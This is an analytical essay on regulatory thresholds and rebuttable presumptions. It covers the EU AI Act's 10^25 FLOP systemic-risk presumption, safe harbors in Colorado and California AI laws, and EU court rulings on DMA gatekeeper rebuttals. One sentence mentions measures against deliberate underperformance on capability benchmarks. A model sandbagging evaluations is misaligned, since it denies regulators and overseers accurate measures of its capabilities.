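The guidelines also use the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52. Where a provider disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission will ask whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The wording comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, and the EU courts have already interpreted it there. Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than demonstrating that it is wrong, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious.

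If Aldermoor forecasts scores far below those of the leading models on every broad benchmark, it should succeed under either wording. If it forecasts scores only slightly below theirs, with wide margins of error, it might persuade an official who weighed all the evidence that the model probably falls short. But the doubt would hardly be manifest, so the official could reject the arguments without deciding whether it does. "Manifestly" thus makes the standard work more like a rule, because close cases all end in rejection. If a provider challenged that wording, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union might reject it, because the guidelines don't bind providers and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

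Aldermoor's model may be mediocre in general and still translate Maltese better than any other model. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify whether matching the most advanced models in a single skill is enough. If it were, few specialized models could rebut the presumption. If the test were overall ability, Aldermoor could rebut the presumption, but so could the provider of any model that was weak in general but unusually good at something dangerous.

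A provider may accept that its model has high-impact capabilities and still argue that it presents no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. Otherwise, a company could leave the regulated class by meeting the requirements for that class, and nothing in these provisions would then oblige it to keep meeting them. This exclusion is a rule within the rebuttal standard, and it removes the argument that every large developer could make.

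### The decision and its aftermath

If the Commission intends to reject Aldermoor's arguments, it must first send the company a draft decision and hear its reply. Aldermoor may also see the Commission's file, except for other companies' business secrets. These rights come from general EU law. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties for systemic-risk models apply in the meantime, so a slow decision burdens the provider more than the regulator. According to the European Commission, a provider whose arguments fail has owed those duties since the model met the condition for classification. At a steady pace, Aldermoor's run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 of its 67 days.

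An acceptance is provisional and takes effect when Aldermoor learns of it. Aldermoor must notify again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete or incorrect information. The forecast is something like a condition of the exemption, because the Commission may turn the acceptance into a rejection if the finished model scores far above the forecast. An upgrade could also lead to a rejection, because the Commission treats everything a provider later builds from the same pre-training run as the same model.

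A lenient decision is easier to defend if it can be reopened, but this depends on the provider reporting bad news about its own model. Reopening the decision also does little once the provider has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone can then copy and run the model.

A rejection is harder to revisit. Article 52 allows requests for reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated by individual decision. Neither the article nor the guidelines describe a similar request for a provider that crossed the compute threshold and had its argument rejected. This protects the threshold from being weakened by repeated challenges, but it also means that Aldermoor has one clear opportunity to make its argument and must rely on a forecast to do so.

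Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but does not require it to publish decisions that exempt models. A competitor may have to infer Aldermoor's exemption from the list.

### Models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Here the Act relies on a standard. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. Carey points out that the Act gives no weights for the criteria and leaves it unclear whether the Commission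 must apply all of them.

This standard contains a small presumption. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Market impact is only one of the factors the Commission considers, so reaching that number doesn't classify the model by itself. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study proposing more thresholds of this kind, based on user numbers that most companies already track.

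*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a biology model, because it could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Annex XIII supports this argument to some extent, since it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to conclude that ESM3 performs a wide enough range of tasks.

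How capable such a model must be depends on which text the Commission follows. Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, meaning the model must match the most advanced models. Recital 111 requires equivalence to what is "captured by the set threshold". The two tests were nearly equivalent when the threshold was at the frontier. As the frontier moves away from 10^25, the recital's test becomes easier to meet, because a model need only match the weaker models just above the threshold. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a provider would have good grounds to insist on the harder test in Article 51.

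A designated provider's duties apply only from the day it learns of the decision. After six months, it may ask for reassessment if it can offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider may ask again six months later. The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to notify it that the model had crossed the compute threshold. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by failing to notify.

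### A fixed trigger and a moving standard

The threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission amends it. But the rebuttal depends on whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and the Commission expressly declines to tie that to a fixed level of capability. The longer the threshold stays the same while the most advanced models improve, the more models will exceed it and still have a good argument for rebutting the presumption.

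Suppose the largest training run in the world takes 10^26 FLOP when Aldermoor files, about four times as much as Aldermoor's own run. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs then kept growing fourfold a year, a company that filed the same plan two years after Aldermoor would be using about one-seventieth of the compute of the largest run. The Commission says it will consider both how far a model exceeds the threshold and how well its compute indicates that it is among the most advanced. The later company's model would still exceed the threshold by a factor of 2.3, so the first consideration would be unchanged, but the second would strongly favor release.

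The later model could well be more capable than the earlier one in absolute terms, because algorithms will have improved. It might outperform every model that existed when the Act became law and still not count as one of the most advanced of its time.

If most models just above the threshold are far from the frontier, most of their providers can truthfully say that their models lack high-impact capabilities. If the Commission exempted them all, exemptions would become normal, although the Act allows them only "exceptionally". It could instead apply the word "manifestly" strictly to keep them in, but it would then be regulating models that don't fit the Act's own definition. The requirement that arguments rest on a model's "specific characteristics" does little to solve this problem, because a provider can submit benchmark scores that are low only because the threshold is out of date.

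Whether the drift is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want early notice of new capabilities or coverage of every model that reaches a given level of capability. For early notice, old capabilities matter less, so the threshold should move as models advance. Erben and colleagues favor this use, would aim the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. If the aim is to cover a given level of capability, a model that could help with a biological attack is still dangerous after better models appear, unless society has meanwhile built defenses, a possibility they also raise.

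The standard could at least change in visible steps. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining scores from several benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, with weights based on how the scores vary together. The regulator would choose a reference model to set the cutoff and would update the method every six months. Providers could then see in advance what score counted as "most advanced", and the regulator could loosen the standard only through a decision that others could criticize. Because companies would benefit financially from a low score, the method includes measures against deliberate underperformance.

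*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "moving target problem", in which newer models cause former frontier systems to lose their classification although their risks and uses haven't changed. The definition supports this concern, but the procedure makes that loss less likely for models already above the compute line, because their providers have no clear route to ask again after a rejection. The moving frontier mainly benefits providers whose new models are behind it when they file.

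### Must systemic risk be shown separately?

So far Aldermoor has challenged the inference from compute to capabilities. Legal scholars and technical advisers disagree about the inference from capabilities to systemic risk, which affects how many arguments a provider can make.

On the simpler view, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as presenting systemic risk. Recital 111 supports this view, since under it a model should be considered to present systemic risk if it has such capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the law the same way, as does the Commission in the part of its guidelines that sets out the conditions for classification.

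Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk in a separate provision, which they read as requiring that the risk be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. If capabilities alone were enough, they object, the law would cover every leading model, even one whose near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing systemic harm.

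The wording of Article 52 fits neither view perfectly. It lets a provider show that a model has no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning high-impact capabilities. That would be pointless if the capabilities and the risk were the same. But the provider has to show the absence of risk, so the Commission need not prove its presence. The most natural reading is that high-impact capabilities create a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may rebut separately. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that such a rebuttal is possible. But it refuses to count mitigations, which rules out the guardrails that Hacker and colleagues use as their example, and it gives no example of an argument that would work.

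A separate test of risk could also bring back the paradox of the heap. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The first is a kind of risk that only the most advanced models pose, but older models already pose most kinds to some degree. The second is much broader and covers any risk from abilities that advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text. They would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the law uses the third meaning, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

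The result then depends on which model is used for comparison, and the definition doesn't name one. A provider would naturally choose last month's release over a three-year-old model, because its own model may add almost no risk compared with the newer one.

Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models owe extra duties. Systemic risk would mean serious and widespread harm from a model of any age or ability. Legislators would explicitly choose which models owe the extra duties, using compute, benchmark scores, release dates or company size, and would defend those criteria as a practical choice about where to focus effort. A provider could no longer escape the duties by showing that its model had fallen behind the frontier, because the criteria would not rest on a claim about the frontier.

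### Two looser lines

The Commission's guidelines add two compute tests of their own around the one in the Act.

| Compute test | What it helps decide | Source | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Whether a model is general-purpose | Guidelines | The model's actual range of abilities, in either direction |
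| More than 10^25 FLOP | Whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities | Article 51 | A rebuttal that the Commission accepts; designation can add models below the line |
| A modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute | Whether the company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result | Guidelines | The guidelines call it "indicative" of a significant change in the model |

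Developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The European Commission held a public consultation on a different figure, then chose this one after dropping some research-only models from the examples behind it. The Commission can revise this threshold by rewriting its guidelines, whereas amending the 10^25 threshold requires a delegated act.

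The test has exceptions in both directions. A transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets it but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines use "exceptionally" for both cases, as Article 52 does for rebuttals, but they don't require a filing, assign a burden of proof or specify how strong the evidence must be. Providers apply the test themselves, and the Commission may disagree later. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes replacing the proxy with a generality score that combines measurements of a model's abilities across several cognitive domains.

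A provider could use this looser line to avoid the stricter one. Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the provider of a chess program trained with 10^26 FLOP would have nothing to notify or rebut. That is sensible for chess, but a provider with a borderline model, such as a powerful one for a broad scientific field, has a reason to argue that the model is too narrow to be general-purpose, since the provider can reach that conclusion without asking anyone.

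The one-third test applies to companies that modify other people's models. If a second company retrained Aldermoor's model, it would become the provider of the new version once it used more than one-third of the original training compute, or about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it didn't know Aldermoor's training compute and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be one-third of the relevant statutory or guideline threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission made the test relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

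If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the second company must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit at present. Yet Erben and colleagues note that fine-tuning and similar techniques can greatly improve particular abilities with comparatively little compute. A company could therefore change what a model can do while staying far below the limit. The Commission would then have to fall back on the underlying standard and decide whether the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk was significant.

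## Safe harbors, presumptions and plain thresholds in other AI rules

The provider of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP must persuade the European Commission to remove the model from the regulated class. Other AI laws leave such decisions to the company, a standards body or a court, and some thresholds allow no exceptions. Who decides affects how exceptions spread and whether outsiders can see this happening.

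### A company that exempts itself

The AI Act also has a class of "high-risk" AI systems, which covers applications, such as software for screening job candidates, rather than the general-purpose models they may be built on. Annex III lists uses that put a system in this class, and Article 6(3) excludes some of the listed systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026 to simplify parts of the Act.

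A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act, a system meets this test if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in people's past decisions without replacing their judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

A company that sells a program for copying dates and job titles from CVs into a standard form can treat it as exempt, because this is a narrow procedural task. If the company adds a feature that scores each applicant, the program is profiling people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption contains a conclusive presumption.

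The provider makes the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show the document to national authorities if they ask. An authority can overrule the provider later, but only if it notices the system. Under Article 6(3), unlike Article 52, the provider stays exempt if the regulator does nothing.

The limits on this exemption can therefore erode without any official decision. A company could describe almost any software that stops short of the final decision as preparatory, and if nobody challenges it, its competitors will probably do the same. The register would show a rising number of exempt systems, but not whether the companies' assessments were sound.

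Article 6 limits how far amendments can weaken protection. The Commission may add or modify an exemption condition only on "concrete and reliable evidence" that the class includes harmless systems. It must delete a condition if the evidence shows that deletion is needed to maintain protection, and no change may lower the overall level of protection. Article 51 has no equivalent ban for the compute thresholds. But Article 6's ban binds only the Commission, and companies interpret the conditions day to day.

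### Codes and standards

If the Commission rejects the arguments of Aldermoor, the invented company whose language model exceeds the compute threshold, Aldermoor has to show that it meets the duties for systemic-risk models. It can do this more easily by signing the general-purpose AI code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission has assessed as adequate.

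If Aldermoor signs, the European Commission will focus on monitoring whether it keeps its commitments, and may count those commitments in its favor when setting a fine. Since August 2026, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If Aldermoor doesn't sign, it has to show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Aldermoor may also face more requests for information and for access to its model. The code is a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. This is a mild case of the pattern Morse describes, in which a safe harbor turns into something like a rule.

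Signing still gives less protection than a safe harbor would. The guidelines don't guarantee that a company that keeps every commitment has complied with the Act. The benefit is mostly lighter supervision, which the Commission could withdraw by rewriting the guidelines. A company that opts out of a chapter also loses the benefit for the duties that chapter covers. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

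Harmonized standards have a stronger legal effect. European standards organizations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a model or high-risk system that meets such a standard complies with the Act. EU lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. It applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard for record-keeping would create no presumption about cybersecurity. Article 40 doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to rebut the presumption. The code of practice creates no such presumption, and the Commission regards it as a temporary tool until standards are ready.

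The standards organizations write the conditions for the presumption, and the Commission decides whether to publish the references to their standards. If the organizations decline the Commission's request, miss the deadline or write standards that don't adequately address fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that create the same presumption. A provider may depart from these specifications, but it must then justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

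A change of verb can make a presumption impossible to rebut. Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system with a recognized cybersecurity certificate meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. But a system that satisfies certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed" to meet those requirements, and lawyers usually read "deemed" as ruling out rebuttal.

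### Presumptions in liability law

A presumption has the most effect when it favors the side that would otherwise have to prove the point. AI providers must show that they comply with the AI Act, so the presumption in Article 40 spares them real work. In a lawsuit over an injury, the injured person normally has to prove the case, and a presumption in that person's favor can decide it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, contains several presumptions of this kind. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

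If an AI-controlled heating system starts a fire, the homeowner must prove that the system was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10 of the directive, the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the system did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the fire. If the homeowner has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

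Another presumption in Article 10 may matter more for AI, but its trigger is much harder to check. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if the homeowner shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The directive's preamble gives the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity. Most hybrids use a simple fact to avoid a difficult judgment, but here the court must make one before the presumption applies.

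The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, and courts in 27 countries will decide whether it has succeeded. Until the Court of Justice settles the matter, some courts may find excessive difficulty in every machine learning case and others in hardly any. The manufacturer can avoid the first presumption by handing over the evidence. Breaking one of the AI Act's safety requirements could also lead a court to presume a defect. Following a harmonized standard may therefore help a company in court as well as with regulators, although it doesn't rule out a defect.

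Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act's original wording, repeated in an amending bill from the Colorado General Assembly, created "a rebuttable presumption that a developer used reasonable care" in enforcement actions by the attorney general. The presumption applied only if the developer had complied with the act's specific requirements, such as documentation. The attorney general would normally have had to prove a lack of care anyway, so the presumption was probably useful mainly as a checklist that gave "reasonable care" some definite content.

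Colorado repealed the presumption before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the whole act less than seven weeks before it was due to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two acts, attributes the change to industry pressure and a lawsuit by xAI. The new act requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, and to explain unfavorable decisions.

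Colorado's amended AI law no longer includes the duty of reasonable care, so developers don't need a presumption that they met it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, lists that duty among the important safety requirements the legislature removed.

The new act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, still contains some smaller protections for companies. A company can meet the duty to warn people in advance by posting a prominent notice where they will see it. Insurers that are subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. None of these protections is a defense under other laws, such as those against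 discrimination. The act also allows the attorney general to adopt "presumptions" about when a tool materially influences a decision. A presumption could therefore return to Colorado's AI law, but it would help decide which tools the act covers, not whether a developer had been careful.

### How California's shield shrank

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let private organizations chosen by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional.

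The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the application's developer liable.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The car company would have lost its protection. The family could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which resembles Thayer's bursting bubble. But anyone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the court, so a presumption that disappears when the family produces that evidence leaves the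 developer roughly where it would have been without a certificate.

The presumption was meant to provide certainty, but it might have made lawsuits more expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that it could encourage additional claims and make proceedings more complex.

By January 2026 the presumption was gone from the bill's provisions as described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and must develop the selection criteria by January 1, 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not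 conclusive of" the case.

That is close to what the bill's opponents had wanted. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, and that no special defense was necessary. Before any developer could rely on SB 813, the protection it offered went from a near-conclusive defense to a weak presumption, and then to one piece of evidence among others.

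Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would give developers who publish information about their AI systems immunity from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use those systems. According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), this is not "blanket immunity", because it depends on disclosure and professionals would remain responsible for checking the output.

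The bill appears not to have advanced since its introduction. The American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no later action. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers a selection of AI bills and listed only one as enacted by August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sharing intimate images without consent. The RISE Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

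### Thresholds with no way out

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI, uses a plain threshold to define a frontier model: more than 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot escape the definition by showing that the model is harmless, and no official can add a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations because it seems dangerous.

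Governor Newsom had earlier expressed doubts about this kind of threshold. When he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, he wrote that a key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computation or by their actual risks. The California Assembly Privacy Committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) begins its account of SB 53 with that failed bill. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a compute threshold, in 2025.

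The duties triggered by the new threshold were lighter, though. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which describes, among other things, how it uses industry standards and best practices. Each developer decides much of what its framework contains, so the duty itself has the kind of flexibility that Article 52 allows at the threshold.

Light duties also weaken the case for letting developers seek an exemption for models above the threshold. If developers mostly have to publish documents, regulating a harmless model imposes little burden, so a plain threshold makes sense as long as those documents reduce the risk at all. A plain threshold would be harder to defend if it triggered duties as demanding as the EU's.

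Avoidance or amendment can still weaken California's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but changing the number requires the legislature to pass a law in a public vote.

| Provision | What it offers | Who controls the exit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Exemption from the high-risk class | The provider, unless an authority later objects | Kept after the 2026 amendments |
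| General-purpose AI code of practice | Lighter supervision and possibly lower fines | The Commission | In use |
| AI Act, Article 40 | Presumption of compliance | Standards organizations and the Commission | Depends on published standards |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | Presumptions of defect and causation for injured people | National courts | National laws due December 9 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Presumption of reasonable care | The courts | Repealed before it took effect |
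| California's SB 813 | An audit counts as evidence | The courts | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 |
| Federal RISE Act | Immunity for developers that disclose | The courts | No recorded action since introduction |
| California's SB 53 | No exit | Nobody; only the legislature can move the line | In force |

### The dispute over safe harbors

Supporters of safe harbors value certainty. A developer that can't predict what a court will consider reasonable may overspend on precautions that don't matter, or keep a useful product off the market. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed SB 813 added that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, whereas independent experts could keep the conditions up to date. But developers can rely less on conditions that experts keep revising. The Judiciary Committee objected that immunity is unfair, because a person injured by a certified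 product would have to bear a loss that somebody else caused.

A safe harbor might also spread good practice, because it rewards developers for audits and disclosures they would otherwise skip. TechNet, an industry group, complained in January 2026 that SB 813 lacked "clear incentives". By then, the bill's description no longer mentioned the presumption. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that certification alone could motivate developers, because customers and government buyers would trust certified products more. California will now find out whether that trust is enough of an incentive. No AI safe harbor has operated long enough to show whether safe harbors spread good practice, so the measured evidence comes from other fields, such as mortgage lending.

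Critics fear that developers will do only the minimum. The committee argued that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers, and that a company using the product would even have a reason not to look, since what it learned might later make its misconduct appear intentional. This objection is strong against the original SB 813 but much weaker against a rebuttable presumption, which an injured person could overcome by showing that the developer ignored a known danger. However, making the presumption easier to overcome also makes it less of a reward for developers, which was the problem with the amended SB 813.

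Another worry is that the industry will write its own conditions. Certifiers that compete for clients may lower their standards to attract them, and Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier itself. Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected instead that the bill shut industry out of the certifying bodies, which might then miss what was workable. The final law is meant to draw on the industry's knowledge without giving it control. Engineers from competing AI companies will sit on the working groups that advise on standards, and a verification organization may charge market rates but may not make its fee depend on the result. But developers will still choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

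Auditors' standards could slip without any change to the statute and without any official granting an exception. California requires each verification organization to report annually on its methods and funding, so outsiders will be able to compare the reports from year to year, except for anything the organization redacts as a trade secret or for security reasons.

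## Court rulings on the EU's gatekeeper presumption

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law on large online platforms, contains a presumption much like the AI Act's. A platform above certain size thresholds counts as a "gatekeeper" unless its owner can show that, "exceptionally", it isn't one. Companies have filed rebuttals since July 2023 and the EU courts have started to rule on them, so the DMA is the best available guide to how judges might interpret the AI Act's rebuttal provision.

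### Three standards with numbers attached

Gatekeepers owe extra duties to the businesses and consumers that depend on their platforms. *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), a ruling on TikTok's owner, ByteDance, by the lower of the EU's two main courts, explains how Article 3 of the DMA identifies gatekeepers. A company must meet three requirements, each of which is a standard with its own numerical trigger.

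| Requirement | Trigger for the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
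| An entrenched and durable position, now or soon | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

A company that crosses the thresholds must notify the European Commission and may attach a rebuttal. Under Article 3(5), the Commission may immediately reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments meet that test, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

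In practice there is a third outcome, because the Commission sometimes accepts a rebuttal outright. It did so for Samsung's web browser, one of the cases in Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the TikTok litigation. ByteDance pointed out in court that the Commission had described a stricter test for this outcome, requiring arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" show that the company doesn't meet the requirements.

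The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after an investigation that it aims to finish within 12 months. It used this power in April 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. So the thresholds, like the AI Act's 10^25 line, don't give companies below them a safe harbor.

### Fifteen rebuttals

The table covers 15 services whose owners tried to rebut the presumption between 2023 and early 2026.

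| Service and owner | Main argument | Commission's decision | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (Alphabet) | Email is open, so businesses can reach Gmail users from any provider | Accepted, September 2023 | No |
| Outlook.com (Microsoft) | The same | Accepted, September 2023 | No |
| Samsung's browser | Little use compared with the leading browsers | Accepted, September 2023 | No |
| iMessage (Apple) | Few businesses use it to reach customers | Accepted, February 2024 | Yes |
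| Bing (Microsoft) | Small next to Google Search | Accepted, February 2024 | Yes |
| Edge (Microsoft) | Small next to the leading browsers | Accepted, February 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft Advertising | Small next to the leading advertising services | Accepted, February 2024 | Yes |
| TikTok (ByteDance) | A recent challenger with low EU revenue | Rejected, September 2023 | No |
| Messenger (Meta) | Carries a tiny share of messages between businesses and consumers | Rejected, September 2023 | No |
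| Facebook Marketplace (Meta) | Mainly a place for consumers to sell to each other | Rejected, September 2023; a court later annulled the decision | No |
| X Ads (X) | Small scale in online advertising | Accepted, May 2024 | No |
| TikTok Ads (ByteDance) | Small scale in online advertising | Accepted, May 2024 | No |
| X | Not an important route for businesses to reach users | Accepted, October 2024 | Yes |
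| Apple Ads | Very small scale in online advertising | Accepted, February 2026 | No |
| Apple Maps | Low use in the EU | Accepted, February 2026 | No |

The Commission accepted 12 of the 15 rebuttals (80%), seven outright and five after an investigation. Every investigation opened in response to a rebuttal ended with the company's release for that service. For rebuttals not accepted outright, the outcome has therefore depended so far on whether the Commission opened an investigation.

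Most of the large platforms did not escape designation, even though the Commission accepted 80% of rebuttals, a high rate for an exit that the law calls exceptional. In September 2023 the Commission designated 22 services, including the three whose rebuttals it rejected, and it eventually released seven others from that round. About a quarter of the 29 services therefore escaped. The count of rebuttals also leaves out companies that dropped an argument in private before filing it. Meta, for example, had at least six meetings with the Commission before it notified.

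### What "manifestly" means

ByteDance agreed that TikTok had crossed every threshold. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the user threshold. ByteDance argued that it still lacked a significant impact on the EU market, because its European revenue was low and its market value came mostly from its business in China. It also complained that the Commission had ignored non-numerical evidence and demanded too much proof.

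The DMA's preamble directs the Commission to consider only matters that "directly relate" to the numerical thresholds, and it rules out arguments about market definition or economic efficiency. The court held that other evidence can count, with or without figures, as long as it bears directly on one of the presumptions. For the third presumption, the preamble mentions only the number of years for which the company has met the thresholds. The court reasoned that if no other evidence were permitted, nobody could ever rebut this presumption, which would make it conclusive even though it is rebuttable under the DMA.

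A company can't use its rebuttal to change the thresholds that trigger the presumption, however. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its market value exceeded the alternative threshold of €75 billion. If low turnover alone were enough to rebut the presumption, a company would in effect have to cross both thresholds for the presumption to hold.

ByteDance argued that "doubts" or first-impression evidence should be enough to trigger an investigation. The court required more, reading the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" to mean that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. But it added that the Commission could not demand evidence that conclusively disproved a presumption.

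The phrase concerns both how much doubt there is about a platform's status and how clearly the company has shown that doubt. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a platform is not an important gateway. The company would lose if it had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. But a 40% chance could well amount to a serious and obvious doubt. On that reading, a company that showed the doubt very clearly would earn an investigation, even though nobody would yet know whether it was right. ByteDance relied on this distinction in its appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to MLex's *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, the company said that it only had to call its status into question, not prove it wrong.

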